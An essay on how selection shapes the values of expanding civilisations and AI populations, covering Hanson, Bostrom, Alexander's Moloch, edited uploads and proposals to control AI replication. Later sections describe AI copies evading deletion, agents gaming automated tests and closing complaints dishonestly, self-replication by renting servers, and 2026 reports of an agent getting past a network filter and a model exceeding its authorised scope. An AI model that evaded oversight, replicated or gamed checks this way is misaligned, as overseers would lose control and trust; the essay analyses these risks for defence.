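Agents in a market can accumulate wealth without travelling, but Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asked what selection would favour if agents had to reach resources first to get them. In his model, a probe reaches a star, builds industry there and launches more probes, which do the same elsewhere. He assumed that nobody can enforce ownership of unsettled stars, which seems plausible when the claimants travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumed that colonists differ in their values and that the process runs long enough for selection to determine which colonists are at the front.

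Each colony has to decide how long to stay at its star. If it leaves early, it has few probes, and they may all die on the way. If it leaves late, others get ahead. Colonists at the front end up with whatever strategy achieves the highest value of

x / T, as long as G ≥ 1

where x is the distance from one star to the next, T is the time between one landing and the next, and G is the average number of a colony's probes that survive to found new colonies. At the highest sustainable speed, G is exactly 1. If it were higher, some colonists could leave a little sooner and pull ahead without dying out. A colony at the front might therefore use up its star's best resources to launch a million probes and expect to lose all but one.

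Investment in each probe could be just as extreme. Suppose every light-year carries the same risk and only one ordinary probe in a trillion would survive a journey. A probe tough enough to halve the risk per light-year would have a one-in-a-million chance, so it would be worth using up to a million times as many resources to build it.

Hanson found that colonists would have "infinite patience" about investments whose returns kept up with the front, but would discount anything that fell behind it. This is a much narrower kind of patience than the market rewards. A colonist might wait thousands of years for a probe to land, yet leave a star as soon as staying there slowed the journey. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

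Hanson didn't model what might happen to the trunks. Slower colonists with different values could follow and use what the first wave had left. If they travelled at 79% of the first wave's speed, they would cover about half as much volume. On a mailing list that year, Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at borders, leaving the interior fairly calm. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out.

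The number of hops also matters, because selection acts over generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make many short hops, whereas a civilisation could send probes straight to distant destinations and so go through only a few generations. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that launching a project to settle the whole reachable universe would be relatively simple for a civilisation that already spanned the stars. If they are right, the people who launched the first probes might influence the outcome more than the race would.

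*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (Buhler, 2023) extends Hanson's idea to values in general. Some values encourage expansion more than others, so we should expect the civilisations with the most territory to have those values, all else equal. Buhler distinguishes selection within a civilisation from selection between civilisations, and thinks the first would matter much more unless a civilisation fixed its values early.

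Buhler calls the thesis "trivially true" but is unsure how strong the effect would be. A commenter on the post thinks selection within our civilisation is fairly weak, because selection requires many different agents competing over a long period, and the people now competing to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more grasping than average. Another points out that physics might limit the differences in how fast civilisations expand. If even a mildly ambitious civilisation can travel at 99% of the speed of light, a fanatical one that reaches 99.9% covers less than 3% more volume in the same time.

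### Wanting resources without limit

In a later email, Hanson (2003) made a stronger claim than his model of the frontier supports. He wrote that without unified control of the universe, the only natural preferences are those that produce the most progeny, "regardless of other consequences". The model predicts only what colonists at the front will do, and agents can do the same thing for different reasons.

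An agent that wants a million galaxies for a utopia has the same reasons to expand as one that wants every galaxy, so selection can't favour either until the first has its million. After that, the agent with unlimited wants gains a larger share. An agent that is content with one star system would soon have a negligible share of the universe, but it might keep that system forever if nobody could take it.

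### Expanding first and being kind later

Selection may have much less effect on values than Hanson suggested if agents with different aims can follow the same strategy, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates it with a utilitarian competing against a machine that wants paperclips. On this view, selection removes impatience but not kindness, because the utilitarian can do everything the machine does until the end, when one of them makes happy beings and the other makes paperclips.

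But copying a rival's strategy only preserves an agent's share. If kind agents start with 1% of the resources, then under this assumption they will probably end with about 1%.

It also doesn't require kind people to be good at fighting or trading. Carlsmith gives the example of a parent who hires a security guard to protect her children. The guard supplies the labour, but the parent's values direct it. Similarly, very competitive AIs could gather resources for people who couldn't compete at all, provided the AIs really served them.

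Buhler cites a version of this argument that Carl Shulman made in 2012. Shulman imagined a race between Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with people leading rich and happy lives, and Locusts, who only want to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies accessible to them, and only then start creating happy people.

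Their probes would have to carry instructions to do this, but a probe already needs a huge library of science and engineering, and the extra instructions might add one part in a billion to it. Since most of a probe is engine, shielding and machinery, Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or about four days, and random differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

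In an infinite universe, even that tiny handicap would eventually be decisive. But cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the competition is finite.

### How large a handicap has to be

Suppose two lineages start with equal resources and the faster one doubles its resources 100 times. If the slower one grows 0.1% more slowly, it doubles 99.9 times and ends with about 48% of the total. If it grows 1% more slowly, it ends with a third, and at 5% more slowly, about 3%. A hundred doublings is a high estimate. Hanson wrote in a 1998 paper that we can see more than 10^20 star systems. A lineage that began with one system would reach 10^20 after about 67 doublings.

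Kindness puts a lineage at a much greater disadvantage if it slows growth permanently than if it uses up resources only once or for a limited time. Suppose two lineages start with equal resources. If one gave away a tenth of its resources at the start and then grew as fast as its rival, it would still end with 47% of their combined resources. If it instead grew 5% more slowly for the first ten doublings and then matched its rival, it would end with 41%. An AI could therefore probably take very good care of everyone alive today and keep a large share, but it would lose nearly all of that share if it took equally good care of every new generation until it reached the last galaxy.

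These figures assume that the lineages grow without interfering with each other, which may be wrong if they want the same stars. Suppose one civilisation spends an extra thousand years considering whether its plans would cause suffering. If its rival started a billion light-years away and travels equally fast, the delay moves the border between them by only 500 light-years, but if the rival started from the same planet, it could reach every star first. This supports Buhler's view that selection would be more severe within a civilisation than between civilisations.

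### When the reply fails

Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, partly because some values forbid tactics that win. An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't copy a rival that does both, and an agent that cares about suffering may be unwilling to copy a strategy that causes a lot of it. Also, if only one side has to keep fragile humans alive, the other can gain leverage by threatening them.

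Care for the present is similar, since an agent that thinks people shouldn't have to wait billions of years for good lives can't delay its spending until the competition is over. The handicap figures suggest that this is a serious problem only if the spending keeps pace with growth.

Postponing kindness also makes it easier to lose. While an agent is only expanding, its plan to be kind later has no effect on what it does, so selection doesn't preserve the plan. If each generation had a 1% chance of dropping the plan and nobody restored it, about 37% of lineages would still have it after 100 generations. Digital agents can use error-correcting codes to protect their instructions from accidental changes, but successors might still revise the plan on purpose. Carlsmith notes that agents who don't mind how their successors' values change can save the resources that others use to prevent such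 changes.

The assumption is hardest to defend when the race itself destroys resources. Suppose two rivals each burn 90% of what they find in order to travel slightly faster. Neither gains on the other, and together they lose nine-tenths of the universe. If both want the resources for something else, whether utopias or paperclips, they would gain from a treaty to slow down. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such treaties, but he worries about an agent that wants to consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and no one could offer it a deal it would prefer to doing so.

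Carlsmith admits that it is "a little cheat-sy" to test good values against whichever rival would beat them, since such locusts may never exist. In a 1950 passage that Blume and Easley quote, the economist Armen Alchian made a similar point about firms, comparing them to runners in a race that the fastest wins even if all of them are loafing. But Carlsmith also suspects that agents gain an advantage as they come to value power and growth for their own sake, so a population might gradually move towards locusts.

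One reason for doubt is that an agent has to value many other things correctly to win a long race. In the market results, agents lose ground through false beliefs as well as impatience, and an agent that burns resources at every opportunity may burn some that it will need later. A locust that values expansion over the whole race would avoid that mistake, but it would have to be as patient and careful as the Eudaimonians. Its only advantage would come from usefully burning resources that the Eudaimonians would rather keep. Nobody knows how large that advantage would be, because it depends on the physics of very fast travel.

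### Once every star has an owner

When no unclaimed resources remain, speed no longer brings any advantage. Agents that had put off consuming resources could begin, and they would have no reason to burn the last stars they settled, since those stars couldn't help them reach any others. Shulman's Eudaimonians would cut back on wasteful speed well before then, as the number of unclaimed places fell.

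Selection could continue through trade. Blume and Easley's results assume bounded total wealth, which fits a fully settled universe better than a growing economy. An agent that sold its stars to pay for a few centuries of high consumption would lose its share of wealth to more patient agents. An agent that spent only the income from its stars, without selling or borrowing against them, could keep its share while supporting as many happy lives as that income allowed.

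All of this requires secure ownership. If attackers could take stars easily, each owner would have to keep spending on weapons, and a locust would have no interest in a treaty to limit weapons. The most patient plans might then do worst, because an agent planning to make its resources last a trillion years would have to defend them that whole time.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, because resources are far away and an attacker would need to use much more than the defender. On that basis, the commenter estimates that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. The main argument against a defensive advantage is that the most efficient structures may be too large to dodge an attack. The same commenter sees a roughly 40% chance that advanced agents could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change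 in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. In that case, even an agent with a single star might be able to ruin the rest.

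## Whether competition would eliminate consciousness and leisure

Shulman's Eudaimonians could expand for billions of years before making anyone happy, because a probe works just as well if nobody enjoys the trip. If most other work is like that, competition might remove enjoyment from the economy, and perhaps experience too. Bostrom set out this worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), 125 years after Eliot's narrator imagined a planet of unconscious machines. As a list of premises, his argument runs:

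1. Engineers will be able to divide digital minds into modules and copy, replace or remove each one.
2. Some things that people value for their own sake, such as play, art, friendship and perhaps experience itself, use resources and don't earn them back.
3. Minds that drop these things will therefore leave more copies than minds that keep them.
4. Nobody will stop this.
5. Therefore, the world could become rich and highly intelligent but contain almost no one for whom it is good.

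In Bostrom's first scenario, uploads stop doing their own arithmetic and rent a better module for it, then do the same for language and planning. The cheapest arrangement may eventually be a network of standard modules that includes no person and may not be conscious. In his second scenario, minds stay conscious but do dull work all the time, because humour, dancing and love no longer help anyone compete.

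He calls agents that pursue worthwhile lives "eudaemonic", from the Greek for flourishing, and contrasts them with agents that only maximise fitness. A eudaemonic agent writes songs because it likes them, while a fitness-maximiser writes them only if doing so leads to more copies of itself. The two may behave alike as long as writing songs has that effect. People today are not fitness-maximisers, since contraception is popular and few men compete to donate to sperm banks. But our circumstances have changed much faster than our genes can adapt, so our present success doesn't show that eudaemonic agents would outcompete fitness-maximisers in the long run.

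In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the extreme case as a society of economic miracles with nobody there to benefit, "a Disneyland with no children". The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quotes the passage in his post *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014). Bostrom hedges, but Alexander is "pretty sure" that Malthusian competition among minds that can edit themselves and each other would eliminate everything that isn't as productive as possible.

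### Trimming a worker one piece at a time

Suppose Nora is an uploaded auditor who checks companies' accounts, and her employer can edit her mind. It makes six changes:

1. She no longer needs short breaks.
2. She stops wondering about anything outside the accounts.
3. She stops making up jokes about the companies she audits.
4. She stops thinking about her friends, and soon has none.
5. Her pride in a clean audit and her dread of missing something become two numbers that steer her attention, and she feels neither.
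6. Direct links between modules replace whatever was left of her point of view.

If each edit raises her output by 3%, all six raise it by about 19%. If competition has driven fees down until a fully edited auditor just covers its running costs, the original Nora would earn only 84% of her running costs, and an auditor who refused only the last edit would earn 97%. Neither could continue for long without savings or another income. This could happen even if nobody dislikes consciousness, since the employer may know only that the sixth edit raises output by 3%.

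People with different views of what makes a life good will disagree about where to stop. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, could accept the first four edits if Nora stayed as cheerful as before. Someone who thinks that knowledge and friendship are good in themselves would object to the second and fourth even if she felt no worse. On the theory that a good life means getting what you want, none of the edits has to count as a loss, because each removes a desire along with its object. This seems to be a problem for the theory.

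She might well consent to each edit if asked about them one at a time. She would lose little from the first, and after the second she may care less about what the third and fourth would remove. But her consent means less each time, because the previous edit changed the person giving it. It would be fairer to ask the original Nora about all six at once. She would presumably refuse, since the last edit leaves nobody to enjoy the extra income.

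Her refusal might not matter much. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Alexander's review of *The Age of Em*, points out that even if 99% of people were morally horrified, an em economy could run on copies of the 1% who don't mind. Hanson suggests in the book that ems may suppress their sexuality to save time, perhaps with an on-off switch. Alexander expects stronger edits, such as a permanent dose of simulated stimulants that would keep workers' minds from drifting. He also worries about employers controlling the switch to a worker's reward centre. Workers could then feel wonderful while thinking only about their task, and a hedonist might have to call that a great success.

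People would also have a financial reason to invent such edits. A reader commenting on Hanson's reply to the review imagines an edited em that does the same work with 10% less processing power. If its copies paid 5% of their wages to the researchers who made the edit, they could still undercut their rivals and take over a whole industry. The researchers would collect 5% of that industry's wages until somebody found a better edit.

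### Whether consciousness could disappear

Whether the sixth edit could remove consciousness depends on what consciousness is. Functionalists think a mind is conscious because of how its parts interact, whatever they are made of. On this view the loss is possible, because two systems can produce the same audit through different internal processes. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely among its specialised parts. A redesign that connected each module only to the next one could end the broadcast.

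Other theories imply that the loss happens earlier. If consciousness requires a living body, Nora lost it when she became software. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical structure of the hardware, and similarly implies that software on an ordinary computer would not be conscious. On these views, the edits remove no experience because the upload had none, and a society that replaced people with uploads would be Bostrom's Disneyland even before any edits.

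If being conscious is just a matter of behaving like a conscious being, machines that keep behaving that way cannot lose consciousness. Panpsychists, who think that all matter has some experience, would say that experience survives any change to the machines, though there might be no one left who could enjoy anything.

Even where a theory allows consciousness to be lost, selection would favour losing it only if it were a burden, as Eliot's narrator assumed. People seem to need consciousness to deal with unfamiliar problems and to explain what they are doing, so an auditor without it might be worse at her job. The best reply is that there may be other ways to do these things, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. AI already does a lot of office work, and nobody has shown that this work requires consciousness.

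Alternatively, consciousness may accompany intelligence of any kind, in which case competition can't remove one without the other. If it accompanies only some designs, a cheaper design without it could take over, even though selection wouldn't target consciousness itself. Customers willing to pay extra for a conscious auditor couldn't prevent this, because they couldn't tell which auditors were conscious. They could reward only the signs of consciousness, which an unconscious auditor might learn to produce.

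Alexander finds one faint hope in an idea he calls "total crackpottery". He speculates that patterns in the trading of countless unconscious agents might begin to copy themselves, evolve, and eventually become intelligent, much as life arose from chemistry. A functionalist couldn't rule this out, but it wouldn't help Nora.

### Whether play and friendship would pay for themselves

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that leisure is more useful than it looks. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind finds hidden problems and opportunities. People who do only their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who manage relationships and office politics, and love and sex can help form relationships. These traits exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson thinks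 engineers would do better to repair and repurpose them than to start again.

Hanson's example is Alexander, who works full time as a psychiatrist and also writes long essays. Hanson doubts that drugs to make Alexander forget sex and concentrate harder would make him much more productive. He thinks there would be demand in an em economy for many copies of Alexander more or less as he is.

This is a good argument about the first generation of ems, whose engineers would barely understand the brains they were editing, but it gets weaker as the engineers learn more. Breaks help human brains, but the first edit removes the need for them. Although curiosity is useful, a firm may not need much of it. If one auditor in a thousand can discover new kinds of fraud and the rest can apply her methods, the firm can keep her curiosity and remove everyone else's. Hanson says he can't see thoughtless workers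 being the most productive in the early em era, but he offers no assurances about the long term.

Art and play might also survive as displays of ability. A mind that can write a difficult poem in its free time shows potential partners that it has ability to spare. Bostrom replies that digital minds may find ways to prove their abilities that take fewer resources, such as letting a trusted inspector examine them. He adds that displays that use many resources aren't necessarily worth having. At some potlatch ceremonies, for example, rival Kwakiutl chiefs competed for status by destroying their own wealth.

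Nora could also pay to stay as she is. If she owned shares that covered a fifth of her running costs, she could refuse all six edits and still have a little left over. The comparison of growth rates showed that minds can survive a small enough handicap even over cosmic distances. But if she made copies of herself, she would have to divide the shares among them, so minds like hers could survive without ever being typical. Surviving as a small minority may still be worth a lot. If minds like Nora's went from 100% of a population of a million to 1% of a population of a trillion, there would be 10,000 times as many of them. Whether that world is better than ours would depend mostly on whether the other 99% suffer.

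### Moloch

Alexander gave the argument its most general form in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, Moloch, a god of child sacrifice, stands for whatever fills the world with prisons and asylums that nobody seems to want. Alexander uses the name for traps in which everyone would prefer a different outcome but no one can reach it alone. People competing for one thing find they can get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice do better until everyone has made it, and then nobody has an advantage and everyone has lost what they sacrificed.

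One of his examples is an island where rats live in comfort and make art until their numbers reach the limit of the food supply. A sect that gives up art to spend more time looking for food loses slightly fewer members each generation, and eventually no rat makes art. Alexander adds that any sect that tried to bring art back would go extinct within a few generations. That would be true only if making art greatly reduced the number of offspring that survived. If artistic rats had 2% fewer surviving offspring and began as half the population, they would take about 227 generations to fall to 1% of the population.

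His fourteen examples also mix selection with other processes. Cancer is selection in the strict sense, because the cells that divide fastest leave the most descendants. In an arms race, however, the same governments stay in power and buy more missiles because their neighbours did. The difference matters for Nora because governments that are unhappy with an arms race still exist and can negotiate an end to it, which minds eliminated by selection can't do.

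Alexander names four things that now limit such traps: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers and voters, and coordination. For example, a coffee grower will lose customers by cutting quality too far and workers by cutting wages too far. He thinks technology threatens the first three. Rapid copying uses up spare resources, edits like Nora's remove physical limits, and machines can replace the workers and customers the grower has to please.

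Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) takes the last of these changes to its conclusion. In its example, one company makes mining robots out of steel, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each sells to the other, so both could keep growing without making anything a person wants. Alexander admits that the real economy is vastly more complicated. The example leaves out the owners, who would normally want dividends to spend on something else. The loop excludes people only if the companies own themselves, or if their owners are banks and firms that also pursue only growth.

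Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that niceness can triumph if behaviour is 95% selfish instead of 100%. This is plausible for humans, whose dispositions change slowly and who can recognise and reward one another's decency. Among minds that anyone can copy and edit, though, the remaining 5% is subject to selection like any other trait. It would last only if it gave those minds a competitive advantage, put them at very little disadvantage, or had someone to protect it.

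### Hanson on our descendants

Hanson also disputes that such changes would be a disaster. In *The Age of Em*, he suggests that em lives may differ from ours as much as ours differ from farmers' lives, or farmers' lives from foragers'. He argues that farming pushed people into values that suited it, and that wealth has since let us drift partway back toward foragers' values. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases him as saying in a debate that we are extreme farmers at work, where we accept hierarchy and obedience, and foragers at home. Econlib (2013) quotes him as expecting that our poorer descendants will return to something more like farmers' morality and will mention us mainly as an example of backwardness.

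He applied the point to AI in a 2023 article. On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) quotes him as saying that human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants", and that fighting them because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". But Huxley's warning against confusing what evolves with what is good applies here too, and people can love music and their children without caring what selection favours next. AIs also don't carry our genes, so it is unclear that natural selection would reward favouring them the way it rewards favouring our children.

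Alexander accepts that our ancestors would be horrified by us and that our values are partly an accident. He objects to people who approve in advance of whatever their descendants will value, because they usually imagine values slightly more progressive than their own. He asks whether he may still defend what he calls "my provincial arbitrary values". *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* similarly argues that earlier humans needn't endorse the drift of later values just because it happens. If Hanson is right that values would drift a long way even without AI, people who dislike the result have a reason to try to change the direction of that drift.

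Hanson's history also has no precedent for the later edits. Foragers, farmers and office workers had much the same brains, and all of them could enjoy a meal or miss a friend. His opponent in the debate that Lantz describes says she wouldn't mind coming to enjoy different foods, but she would mind no longer caring whether she had food she liked. If Nora came to love auditing as her ancestors loved hunting, that would be like a change of food, and Hanson could fairly ask what was wrong with it. But after the fifth edit, she has no feelings about her work at all.

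## Ways to prevent or steer selection among AIs

Nora's employer could make all six edits because nobody stopped it. Bostrom's argument includes this lack of intervention as a separate premise. People who reject that premise can weaken any of the Lewontin conditions by reducing variation among AIs, interrupting heredity or changing which traits help an AI spread. They can also try to end the competition that pushes people into bad trade-offs.

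### Checking new variants

A vendor could prevent selection among its agents by making them all identical, but few people would want that, because clients need different things and a fault in the single design would affect everyone at once. It is more practical to check new variants before they spread. The abstract of *Evolvable AI* on The Living Library proposes treating model variants "as genetic material". According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, this would include reviewing where adapters and merged models came from. Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools and adapters, and to sign each variant so that they could revoke it.

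With such records, a vendor that discovered the corner-cutting habit could trace the agents that had inherited it. But the records would miss agents whose developers don't keep them. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an open-weight model doesn't have to sign anything, and a rival's model trained on the vendor's transcripts can pick up the habit without appearing in the records.

Hendrycks suggests internal constraints, which let agents have different goals but limit how they can pursue them. One is an artificial conscience, a separate module that examines each action an agent is considering and blocks the unacceptable ones, even when nobody is watching. He also suggests making AIs report their beliefs honestly, and using neural networks to inspect other networks for dangerous plans.

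Hendrycks's main worry about honesty is self-deception. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people hide the truth from themselves to hide it better from others, and Hendrycks cites a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. An agent that sincerely believed silent customers were satisfied would pass an honesty test and still close their complaints. If inspectors removed only the agents that knew they were cutting corners, the sincere ones would spread. Vendors could also switch off a conscience that blocked profitable actions, so a rule requiring one would have to apply to vendors as well as agents.

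### Controlling replication

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to approve each deployment and any attempt by an AI to host itself. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research calls this their most important recommendation and says that central human control over reproduction must be "absolute and complete".

Researchers who work on evolving robots had similar ideas earlier. In 2021 *Robot Evolution* proposed that robots should reproduce only in a central facility, which could limit their numbers, test each new robot before release and shut the whole process down. That won't work for populations that have to evolve outside such a facility, such as waste-eating organisms. For these, *Embodied artificial evolution* proposed a kill switch in 2012, perhaps modelled on the "suicide genes" of synthetic biology. It warned that the organisms might evolve a way around the switch that its designers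 hadn't imagined.

Because software isn't produced in one place, cloud companies and the sites that host models would have to take part in any controls along with developers. Rana and Singh propose that agents not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and that developers test in advance whether they can shut agents down. Regulators would first check whether a system can create new instances, pass on its prompts or code, vary them, and reach outside resources, and whether it faces selection. They would have little concern about a chatbot that forgets every conversation but a lot about an agent that rewrites its own tools and can rent servers.

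These limits target feral AI and would do little about ordinary market selection. Clients approved every copy of the corner-cutting agents, so a rule requiring human approval would have changed nothing. To end the corner-cutting, the vendor has to keep new agents from inheriting it, for example by retraining successors faster than clients spread it.

Few existing rules restrict AI replication directly. The EU's AI Act mentions models that copy themselves only in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no legal duties. The Act does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Neither law bans autonomous replication. Hacking laws cover people who use an AI to break into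 computers, but may not apply to an AI that pays to rent a server.

Company policies are also fairly weak on this point. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 made autonomous replication a "research category", meaning the company would study it but had set no threshold at which it had to act. In August 2026, Axios reported that the company planned to revise its rules (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

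International statements go further but are not binding. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 declared that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, gave self-replication as an example of what governments should prohibit and asked them to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. By early October, there was little sign of an agreement.

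Boudry, who thinks the danger is further off, also supports a ban on self-replicating agents. In their reply to him, Müller and colleagues compare the situation to the years before COVID-19, when scientists already knew how new animal viruses could reach people and stricter rules could have made that less likely. Their case for acting early doesn't depend on how soon feral AI will arrive, because it is much easier to keep a population at zero than to return it to zero. Boudry notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease ever eradicated.

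### Controls that leave survivors

If some AIs escaped, attempts to delete them could make the survivors harder to delete. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that any imperfect control selects most strongly for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Suppose 10,000 copies of an escaped AI are running, and ten of them hide well. Each sweep by security teams deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 20% of the hidden ones, and the survivors multiply tenfold before the next sweep. After three sweeps only about 500 copies remain, but nearly all of them hide well, so the apparent success is temporary. Just before the fifth sweep, there are about 41,000 copies.

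Partial control still limited growth, since without it the four rounds would have produced 100 million copies if there had been room for them. The argument also applies only if copies differ in how well they hide and pass that difference on to their own copies.

Keeping the population small also makes a resistant variant less likely to arise. Suppose one copy in a million is a variant that the security teams' software can't find. A population that makes 10 million copies a month will produce about ten such variants a month, while one that makes 10,000 will produce about one every eight years.

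Using several controls at once also helps. If two detection methods each miss one new variant in a million, for unrelated reasons, only one in a trillion will evade both. It is better to introduce the methods together, because otherwise the population could adapt to the first before it met the second. Hendrycks compares safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, which block light when their holes don't line up. It is hard to guarantee that the methods will fail independently, though, because an AI that learned to disable a computer's monitoring software might escape both at once.

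*How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* reports a widely accepted view in agriculture that pesticides stay effective longer if farmers use them to contain pests instead of trying to eradicate them. Resistant pests compete with those the chemical can still kill, so they have more room to spread once the others are gone. The paper finds that containment might help some cancer patients in the same way, but that in other cases it would fail sooner than the standard treatment.

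Leaving escaped AIs running to compete with worse ones would be reckless, partly because any of them might produce the next resistant variant. Defenders could get much of the benefit of that competition by repairing vulnerable television boxes and servers, which would leave hidden copies of every variant fewer places to go.

Boudry expects a contest between tame and feral AIs that neither side would win for good. He argues that malware has caused no true catastrophe in decades and that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. A commenter on his post adds that feral dogs still wag their tails, so escaped AIs might keep some of the docility people had bred into them.

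Boudry mentions an awkward exception in a footnote. Humans drove several species of large animals extinct because we were so much cleverer. He answers that feral AIs would have to compete with tame ones as well as with us. This is reasonable as long as the tame AIs are about as capable as the feral ones and stay tame.

### Changing which traits pay

A vendor whose clients pay for resolved complaints could change what "resolved" means. Hendrycks calls such incentives objectives when trainers use them to reward AIs, and warns that agents often satisfy them in unintended ways. In one boat-racing game, an AI meant to finish the course learned to score points by circling the same three targets, crashing into other boats and catching fire in the process.

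He also tells an anecdote about colonial Delhi, where officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding the snakes to collect it. When the officials stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes, and the city had more cobras than before. The story may be embellished, but it illustrates how a bad trait can persist after the incentive that made it spread is corrected, because the agents that already have the trait are still there.

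Harris recommended objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, so that selection wouldn't reward AIs for deceiving a human judge. He admitted that AIs could still exploit flaws in the test.

Harris's proof requires only that a second trait adds to fitness and evolves independently of capability, so it applies equally well if that trait is skill at exploiting the test. Objective criteria therefore change the kind of gaming that selection favours but don't stop selection for gaming. Using them could still be worthwhile, because an AI that is good at exploiting a benchmark may be less dangerous than one that is good at manipulating people.

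It isn't always less dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have been trying to learn how an automated test scored them. Everyday tests fail too. If the customer-service vendor counted only complaints that customers didn't reopen within 30 days, it would favour agents that settled complaints properly, but also agents that made the "reopen" button hard to find. A better system would also have people the agents can't influence call customers occasionally, so that an agent would have to cheat two very different checks.

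An AI can also cause harm by doing exactly what its users reward. Hendrycks worries that perfectly helpful AIs could leave people unable to manage without them, and that ideal AI companions could make human friends seem like too much trouble. A better test wouldn't prevent this, because users would be getting what they asked for.

Whoever chooses which AIs to copy has to adopt the new criteria. If only one vendor does, its figures will be worse, and its clients may leave before they learn why.

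### Restraining the competitors

Good objectives for individual AIs wouldn't guarantee a good result for the whole population. Hendrycks cites Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which neighbourhoods become segregated even though everyone in them wants some diversity. He therefore proposes an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's book about the state. In it, many AIs with different goals would unite with humans against any AI that tried to dominate the rest. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thinks human groups have long united against would-be tyrants in the same way, helped by weapons that let a weak person kill a strong one.

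A Leviathan changes fitness by making attempts to seize power unprofitable. It works only while no member is stronger than all the others combined. Ninety-nine equal agents could restrain one 50 times as strong as each of them, but not one 150 times as strong. Hendrycks points out that wealth among humans is very unequal, and power among AIs may be too.

A group of cooperating AIs could turn against humans. Hendrycks proposes reducing this risk by making AIs depend on people, as algae in a coral reef depend on coral. The coral shelters the algae, which give it up to 90% of the organic material they make. But he expects evolution to work against this dependence, because humans would slow the AIs down. Including AIs from several developers in the group would help, since copies of one model may share the same faults and be inclined to protect each other.

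Bostrom's 2004 essay proposes a singleton, a single top-level authority that could tax or forbid the strategies that make valuable traits uncompetitive. Suppose agents that have dropped some valued trait earn enough to make 1.05 copies for every one that other agents make. A 5% tax on their earnings would cancel the advantage, so the authority wouldn't need to ban anything or design anybody's values. The difficulty is collecting the tax everywhere. If such agents were 1% of the population and worked where nobody collected it, they would make up half of the population after about 94 generations.

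A treaty could also limit selection among AIs if enough states joined and could verify one another's compliance. Hendrycks is somewhat encouraged by agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which haven't removed those dangers but have probably prevented some disasters. AI may be harder to monitor, because a copy of a model leaves much less evidence than a uranium plant.

### The pauses and pledges of 2026

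A policy change at Anthropic in February 2026 gives some evidence on whether competitors can restrain themselves. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Hendrycks's argument predicts this, since a firm that stops alone may only lose its place to a rival.

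Yet companies did pause later in the year. OpenAI paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training, and the company paused training of its most capable models again. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

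Some executives also called for joint restraint. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

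Governments have promised less. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported the same day that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and further talks are due by November.

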